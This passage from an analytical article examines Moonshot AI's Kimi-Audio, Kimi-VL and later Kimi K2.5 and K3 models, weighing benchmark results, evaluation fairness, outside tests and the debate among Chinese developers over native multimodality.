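The last column matters because Kimi-Audio's largest leads came on datasets that Moonshot had also used for fine-tuning. Such datasets normally keep separate recordings for testing, so the model had not necessarily seen the test answers. But it had been trained on the same task with the same set of labels, and a rival without that training could recognise a tram and still choose the wrong label. MMAU is a better guide to how well Kimi-Audio understands unfamiliar audio, because it is not on the fine-tuning list. Kimi-Audio led there by four to seven points on sound and speech and was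 half a point behind on music. The fine-tuning data also included the five public recognition datasets.

### Conversation

Moonshot used two collections of tests, VoiceBench and OpenAudioBench, to measure how well models answer spoken questions in writing. Kimi-Audio had the best score on all seven parts of VoiceBench and averaged 76.93, against 72.83 for Qwen2.5-Omni. It also had the best score on three of the five parts of OpenAudioBench. It scored lower than Qwen2.5-Omni on reasoning (58.02 against 63.76) and lower than Step-Audio, a Chinese model with 130 billion parameters, on a set of factual questions called Web Questions (70.20 against 73.00).

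Only one test concerned the speech that Kimi-Audio produces. People rated the replies of five models from 1 to 5:

| Model | Emotion | Speed | Style | Empathy | Accent | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 4.05 | 4.21 | 4.54 | 3.87 | 3.65 | 4.06 |
| Kimi-Audio | 4.27 | 4.30 | 4.09 | 3.39 | 3.45 | 3.90 |
| GLM-4-Voice | 3.77 | 3.83 | 4.04 | 3.07 | 3.51 | 3.65 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 4.24 | 3.15 | 4.01 | 3.16 | 2.71 | 3.45 |
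| Step-Audio | 3.33 | 3.25 | 4.14 | 3.05 | 2.87 | 3.33 |

Kimi-Audio was best at following instructions about speed and emotion, but GPT-4o was well ahead on empathy and style. GLM-4-Voice beat Kimi-Audio on accent and Step-Audio beat it on style, though Ding and colleagues mention only the accent result in their discussion. They do not say how many people gave ratings or how many replies each person heard, so small differences such as 4.27 against 4.24 mean little. The test prompts, which Moonshot AI published, are all in Chinese. The ratings do not measure how clear or natural the voice sounds. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2026) later measured this automatically in *UltraEval-Audio* and placed Kimi-Audio last of six models.

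### The evaluation toolkit

Moonshot measured nearly all of its rivals' scores itself, using a toolkit it released alongside Kimi-Audio, because published scores for audio models were hard to compare. If a speaker says "twenty-five" and a model writes "25", one scoring program may count an error while another converts both to the same form first. For open-ended questions, some researchers accepted only an exact match with the expected words, so a correct answer phrased differently was marked wrong. Scores also changed with the wording of the prompt and the settings that control how randomly a model picks tokens.

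The published toolkit counts word errors the same way for every model and uses GPT-4o-mini to judge open-ended answers. It also stores the prompts and settings for each model, so that others, including rivals, can repeat the tests and check the work. These are real improvements, but a common procedure can still be unfair, because a prompt that suits one model may not suit another, and Moonshot knew its own model best. In the toolkit's documentation, *Kimi-Audio-Evalkit*, Moonshot's developers say they could not find the best prompts for every model and ask others to contribute better ones. Scores can depend heavily on how instructions are given. In tests for *LALM-Eval* (2025), another toolkit for audio models, scores on difficult instructions differed by up to 9.5 points depending on whether the instructions were spoken or written.

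Qwen2.5-Omni did worse in several of Moonshot's tests than in Alibaba's own. Alibaba had reported error rates of 1.8% and 3.4% on the two parts of LibriSpeech, while Moonshot measured 2.37% and 4.21%. On MMAU's speech questions Alibaba reported 59.76%, which would cut Kimi-Audio's lead from nearly seven points to less than one. On music it reported 69.16%, which would turn Kimi-Audio's narrow loss into a clear one. Alibaba had its own reasons to choose favourable settings, so its figures are not necessarily the right ones. Kimi-Audio's leads on LibriSpeech and VoiceBench are the most secure results because they hold with either company's numbers.

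Some of the other rivals' scores are poor measures of how well those models understand audio. Step-Audio scored 7.41% on TUT2017, which has 15 kinds of place to choose from, so random guessing would score about 7%. Either nobody had trained it for that task or the prompt did not work.

### Weaknesses Moonshot identified

Ding and colleagues list three problems that they say affect current audio models in general. One is that the text in the training data transcribes speech but does not describe sound. If one person whispers a sentence and another shouts it, the transcripts are identical, and a recording of rain has no speech to transcribe. The researchers want future models to learn from descriptions as well.

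They also consider current representations of audio inadequate. Tokens derived from speech recognition lose acoustic detail, while tokens designed to reconstruct the sound wave keep that detail but capture meaning poorly. Kimi-Audio partly addresses this by combining tokens with continuous features in its input, but the report does not measure how much the features help. GLM-4-Voice uses the same tokens without those features and scored 23 to 30 points lower on MMAU, but its language model and training also differed.

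The third problem is dependence on other speech systems. Whisper and Paraformer transcribed the training data and labelled most of the speech used to train the tokenizer. Kimi-TTS supplied much of the conversation data. Ding and colleagues conclude that models made this way resemble "a sophisticated distillation" of existing systems and can hardly go far beyond them. Kimi-Audio did surpass Whisper at recognition on LibriSpeech, where Zeng and colleagues measured error rates of 2.50% and 4.53% for Whisper, about twice Kimi-Audio's. Fine-tuning on datasets with more reliable transcripts probably explains much of the improvement. Surpassing existing systems may be harder in expressive speech, because most of the replies Kimi-Audio learned from were synthetic.

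### Did generating audio help the model understand it?

Kimi-Audio combines understanding and generation in one language model, as Yang wanted, but only for audio and text. It still needs a tokenizer, which he hoped models might eventually do without. Its autoregressive model generates the content, and flow matching only turns that content into sound. This use of flow matching does not really contradict Yang's earlier dismissal, in ChinaTalk's translation, of the related diffusion method as a route to AGI.

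A bigger problem with using Kimi-Audio as evidence about Yang's conjecture is that the model didn't learn to predict the raw data, which the conjecture was about compressing very well. It learned to predict only the 175 bits a second that the tokenizer keeps, and never the richer features it receives as input. Moonshot evidently did not think the tokenizer's output was enough for understanding, since it added those features.

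Ding and colleagues report no experiment on whether learning to generate audio improved the model's understanding of it. They mention tests that vary the number of passes through the fine-tuning data and the delay before speech begins, but none that compares versions trained with and without the audio-prediction tasks. Comparisons between existing models give mixed evidence. Kimi-Audio beat Qwen2-Audio, which cannot generate speech, on all three parts of MMAU, but Qwen2-Audio beat GLM-4-Voice, which can, by at least 20 points on each part.

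## What outside tests, users and later Kimi models showed

### Downloads and reuse

Developers were still downloading Kimi-VL more than a year after its release. On 26 July 2026, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-VL-A3B* page on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open models, showed 357,000 downloads of the standard model, 146,000 of the first thinking version and 5,260 of the improved version from June 2025. The page doesn't state the period these counts cover, but Hugging Face usually reports downloads for the previous month.

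Download counts are a poor guide to how many people chose the models. Moonshot had marked the first thinking version as deprecated, yet it had 28 times as many downloads as its replacement. Automated systems probably explain much of this, because a test script or server set up to use a model may download it again on every run. Likes, which a user has to click, were much closer, at 449 for the first thinking version, 367 for the June version and 273 for the standard model. Neither measure shows what people did with the models or how well they worked.

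Reuse in other projects is better evidence that a component was useful. MoonViT, Kimi-VL's image encoder, is part of LocateAnything-3B, which finds objects in a picture from a written description. In *LocAnyMed*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) retrained that model on about 210,000 medical examples to mark organs, polyps and other targets on scans and photographs. They counted a predicted box as correct if its overlap with the true box was at least half of the area the two boxes covered together. On new images from the datasets used in training, the model's F1 score, which falls with both missed targets and false alarms, rose from 10.64% to 85.59%. On datasets absent from training, it rose only from 11.87% to 33.63%, which suggests that much of what the model learned was specific to the training datasets.

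Wang and colleagues also altered MoonViT itself: in each of its 27 layers, they tried using some separate parameters for CT, ultrasound, X-ray and optical images. Their work shows that outsiders could adapt the encoder to very different images, but it doesn't measure MoonViT's quality, because the retraining changed the whole model. Developers have also extracted the encoders of later Kimi models. Aquiles-ai's *MoonViT-3D*, for example, is the Kimi K2.6 encoder, repackaged to run in a standard software library.

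### An outside test of Kimi-Audio

Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Memory-Guided Enhancement for Target Perception in Audio-Language Models*, tested Kimi-Audio and two other open models on 20 kinds of sound, from flutes to breaking glass. They used 100 recordings of each kind, first clean and then mixed with three other sounds. Kimi-Audio had to choose the main sound from a list of 20, so random guessing would score 5%. It was right 58.2% of the time on clean recordings and 8.3% on mixtures.

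The question behind the very low score on mixtures was close to unanswerable. The researchers mixed the sounds at −10 dB, which normally means the target had a tenth of the power of the competing sounds. The prompt asked for the "main sound" without naming the target. A listener with perfect hearing would usually have named one of the louder sounds, and the researchers would have marked that answer wrong.

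Their own method raised the score to between 57.6% and 59.7%, depending on how many reference recordings it used. The user first tells the program which kind of sound to listen for. The program has already worked out the average and the main patterns of variation in Kimi-Audio's internal representation of clean examples of that sound. It then adjusts each list of numbers z that represents a moment of the mixture:

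z′ = z + α(ẑ − z)

Here ẑ is the closest approximation to z that the program can build from the chosen sound's average and patterns, and α, between 0 and 1, sets how strong the adjustment is. The adjustment suppresses parts of the mixture that do not resemble the chosen sound. But because ẑ always contains that sound's average, it also gives the model information about the expected answer. Kimi-Audio identified crow calls in up to 84% of the adjusted mixtures but in 45% of the clean recordings, so suppressing other sounds cannot fully explain the higher score.

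Zhou and colleagues checked for this problem by applying the piano adjustment to 100 recordings without a piano. Another of the models, Qwen2-Audio, never mentioned a piano when describing them. However, it had also scored 0% when describing clean piano recordings, so it was unlikely to mention one whatever the adjustment did. The method may be useful when someone knows what to listen for, but the improvement doesn't measure how well Kimi-Audio can pick out a sound unaided.

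The results on clean recordings are more informative. The researchers also asked for a description without a list of options, and they tested whether the model's internal representation of a recording was closest to other examples of the same sound. These are the scores in percent:

| Model | Choosing from 20 options | Free description | Matching internal representations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-Audio | 58.20 | 38.45 | 80.40 |
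| Qwen2-Audio | 66.90 | 32.05 | 87.90 |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 72.50 | 57.30 | 88.95 |

Kimi-Audio came last on two of the three measures, although it had beaten Qwen2-Audio on every part of MMAU in Moonshot's tests. When given the list of options, it averaged about 68% on speech, animals and everyday sounds but 46% on musical instruments. It recognised every piano recording but only 1% of the alto saxophone recordings.

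Yet its internal representations of saxophone recordings matched those of other saxophone recordings 85% of the time. For frog croaks the figure was 100%, though the model never chose the right label. Some of this matching may reflect similar recording conditions, but it suggests that the language model often received the information it needed and failed to connect it with the right word. That fits the complaint by Kimi-Audio's developers that transcripts teach a model what people say but not what other sounds are. Learning to predict audio tokens could not have taught the model this connection by itself, because a recording of a saxophone does not contain the word "saxophone".

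### Adding images early or late

*Kimi K2.5*, Moonshot's report on a model released in January 2026, includes an experiment on how to combine modalities in training, which the Kimi-VL and Kimi-Audio reports lacked. K2.5 has the same three-part design as Kimi-VL but is far larger, with 1.04 trillion parameters, 32 billion of them active for each token. Moonshot calls it natively multimodal, meaning that it was trained on images and text together.

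The researchers compared three training schedules with the same total numbers of text and image tokens. One mixed in 10% images from the start. Another used text alone for the first half and then 20% images, and the third waited until 80% of the way through and then used 50%. In each case images made up 10% of all the tokens. The scores were:

| Ability | 10% images from the start | 20% images from halfway | 50% images from the 80% point |
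|---|---|---|---|
| Visual knowledge | 25.8 | 25.0 | 24.2 |
| Visual reasoning | 43.8 | 40.7 | 39.0 |
| Reading text in images | 65.7 | 64.1 | 61.5 |
| Text knowledge | 45.5 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| Text reasoning | 58.5 | 58.6 | 57.8 |
| Code | 24.8 | 24.0 | 24.0 |

Starting early gave the best result on everything except text reasoning, where it was 0.1 points behind. It beat the late start by more than four points in visual reasoning and in reading text, but by less than one point in text reasoning and code. The table gives a single score for each schedule and no margin of error, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

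When Moonshot added images halfway or 80% of the way through training, performance on text fell before gradually recovering. Moonshot says a sudden change in the data disrupts what the model has learned about language. It had raised the share of images gradually for Kimi-VL because of the same risk.

Since the totals were fixed, an earlier start always meant a smaller share of images in the training mix. The experiment therefore can't show whether the early start helped or the model learned better from images spread thinly through its training. A schedule with many images early and only text afterwards would have helped to separate these two explanations.

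Moonshot added images only about halfway through K2.5's training. It started with a nearly finished version of Kimi K2, which had trained on about 15 trillion tokens of text, and then trained it on about 15 trillion tokens of text and images. Images made up a constant share of the data in this second stage, which is probably what Moonshot means when it says that it followed the lesson of the experiment.

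### Whether images improved performance on text

The comparison of schedules can't establish Moonshot's claim that joint training improves performance on text, because all three models were trained with images. A model trained only on text might have scored higher than all three on text knowledge, which would mean that even the best schedule reduced it.

The stronger evidence comes from reinforcement learning, the source of the gain of about 2.1% that Yang mentioned in March 2026. Moonshot trained K2.5 on tasks that it could not solve without looking at a picture. They included counting and locating objects, reading charts and documents, and answering science and mathematics questions with essential diagrams. Afterwards its scores on three text-only tests had risen:

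| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge and reasoning) | 84.7 | 86.4 |
| GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions) | 84.3 | 86.4 |
| LongBench v2 (long documents) | 56.7 | 58.9 |

GPQA-Diamond has only 198 questions, so a gain of 2.1 points is about four more correct answers. The smaller gain on MMLU-Pro is more reliable because that test has about 12,000 questions. It amounts to roughly 200 more correct answers, so the model very probably did improve on that test.

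It's less clear that the pictures caused the gain. The report compares the model only with an earlier version of itself, and more reinforcement learning on text might have worked as well. Some of the visual tasks were science problems, so they also trained K2.5 in scientific reasoning. Moonshot's researchers suggest that practice in extracting structured information made the model more certain on similar text questions. They could test whether the pictures mattered by training another copy of the model on the same problems with each diagram described in words.

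The same report describes a transfer in the opposite direction, from text to images. Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot fine-tuned K2.5 on text-only examples, including some of writing Python programs. The model could then use such programs on images. To count objects, for instance, it could use a program to convert a picture to black and white and count the separate shapes. Adding examples with images at this stage made the results much worse, possibly because Moonshot had too few good ones. After this fine-tuning, the model still sometimes ignored images, and Moonshot later trained it on visual tasks to correct this.

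K2.5 provides evidence of transfer between modalities, and some of the clearest evidence is for transfer from text to vision. This counts against a strong version of the view that language models need visual data to become more intelligent. It fits Yang's opinion in November 2024 that thinking matters more.

### Learning to see by predicting text

Kimi K3 moved closer to a single training method. For K2.5, Moonshot had still started the encoder from SigLIP, as it did for Kimi-VL, but dropped matching pictures with texts from its own training. K3's encoder, MoonViT-V2, started from random values and learned together with the language model through next-token prediction, according to *MoonViT-V2*, a page that republishes the encoder separately.

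The main reason was stability. According to independent study notes on the technical report, also titled *Kimi K3*, Moonshot compared the new encoder with one that started from SigLIP. In the SigLIP version, the gradients, which determine how much training changes the parameters, stayed larger and often spiked. MoonViT-V2 avoided this and did equally well on vision tests. It has about 400 million parameters, like the original MoonViT, but accepts pictures of up to about 3,584 pixels on each side, twice the limit of Kimi-VL's June version.

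This result supports part of Yang's case for a general architecture that learns different modalities by the same method. K3 learned to interpret pictures without the separate matching task that many developers had considered necessary. The result may not hold for much smaller models trained on less data, according to the notes.

However, K3 resembles Kimi-VL in learning to predict text and not the picture itself, so MoonViT-V2 may still discard details that no text mentions.

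Moonshot promotes K3's vision mainly as a way for the model to check its own work. Its announcement, *Kimi K3*, describes "vision in the loop", in which the model writes the code for a web page or game, runs it, looks at a screenshot and revises the code. Yang made a similar argument in November 2024, when he said a model needs vision to interact. Working this way also makes errors of judgement more consequential, and Moonshot warns that K3 may make unexpected decisions on a user's behalf when instructions are ambiguous.

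The software company Puter tested this ability by planting five visual errors in a website. Cheng reports in *Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 expose widening divide over native multimodality* that K3 compared screenshots and found all five, with no false positives. The test was small, but it used the kind of mistake that is easy to see on a page and hard to find in its code.

### The disagreement among Chinese developers

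Other Chinese companies disagree about how soon such abilities are worth their cost. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has said that effective training requires neither a world model nor multimodality, but that developers will eventually have to make their models multimodal. Jiang Daxin, the founder of StepFun, and Lin Dahua, a co-founder of SenseTime, treat multimodality as more central. Among the large general models of summer 2026, those from Moonshot, Alibaba and ByteDance could interpret images, while those from DeepSeek, Z.ai and Tencent worked mainly with text.

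DeepSeek V4-Flash is the best evidence for waiting, since it suggests that a company could build a very good coding model in 2026 without giving it vision. It has 284 billion parameters, about a tenth of K3's total, and activates 13 billion per token, about an eighth of K3's number. DeepSeek kept the preview's architecture and size for the final version and improved only the later stages of training. The final version did much better than its own preview on DeepSeek's coding and agent tests and overtook the preview of the larger V4-Pro. It also scored 1,577 points on the testing site Arena's public web development ranking, where only a handful of models, including K3, scored higher.

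An unnamed researcher at a leading developer told 36Kr, the Chinese outlet that first published Cheng's article, that multimodality is "more like an add-on" and that the core of the work is completing tasks. Others said that images compete with text, code and mathematics for the model's capacity, so the developer needs a larger model or more data and has to keep adjusting the data mixture. The temporary fall in text performance in the K2.5 experiment is a measured example of this competition.

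A text model can also use a separate vision model as a tool, which is enough for many routine jobs. One multimodal researcher replied that the main model is still "blind" and receives only what the vision model passes on. If a button covers a few letters of a caption, for example, the text model can correct the code only after the vision model detects and describes the problem. A model with its own vision can inspect the page directly, and in reinforcement learning it can also learn from the appearance of the pages it produces. The researcher's argument is plausible, and it matters most in long tasks where the model must look at a screen many times.

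Neither K3's lead nor V4-Flash's success shows whether built-in vision is better than a separate vision tool. K3 topped Arena's separate ranking for interactive websites with 1,679 points, but it is about ten times the size of V4-Flash, so its advantage may have little to do with vision. A fair test would compare two models of the same size and training cost, one with built-in vision and one with a separate vision tool, on both coding and visual work.

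V4-Flash's results are also about coding, a narrower goal than AGI. They show that vision was not necessary for short-term commercial success, but Yang had not claimed that it was. He and Liang may agree more than their companies' products suggest, since both have said multimodality is necessary in the end but have given priority to something else. Several sources told 36Kr that Z.ai and Tencent might move towards native multimodality in their next models. If they do, it will suggest that the dispute was mostly about timing.

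### Generation after Kimi-Audio

Moonshot's later flagship models have not extended Kimi-Audio's work on sound. The model page for *Kimi K3* describes it as understanding text, images and video within one system, but does not mention sound. Neither the page nor the launch announcement presents K3 as generating pictures, video or speech directly. The unified model that Yang forecast in 2024 has therefore arrived only in part, with three kinds of input and text as output.

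K3 can still make visual work by writing code and using software. It drew an animated explanation of its architecture and edited its launch video from 56 existing clips, choosing the clips and timing the cuts to music. Video editing requires understanding images and motion, but K3 did not have to predict the pixels of a new scene. These demonstrations are evidence about planning and visual understanding, but they don't test Yang's conjecture about generation.

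Kimi-Audio does not appear to have had a public successor by late July 2026. Kimi-Audio-7B was then the only collection of audio models Moonshot AI listed on Hugging Face. But the list also lacked a collection for Kimi K2.6, so a newer speech model could have been missing too.

K2.5 scored much higher than Kimi-VL without learning to generate images. It scored 84.2% on MathVision, compared with 56.9% for Kimi-VL's June version. It also scored 63.3% on a revised version of a computer-use test, while the original Kimi-VL scored 8.22% on the earlier version. Its results on perception tests were uneven, with 87.0% on MMVP, which tests basic visual distinctions, but only 36.5% on BabyVision. Training it to predict images might reduce such weaknesses, as Yang's conjecture would suggest, but so might a better encoder or more training on similar tasks.
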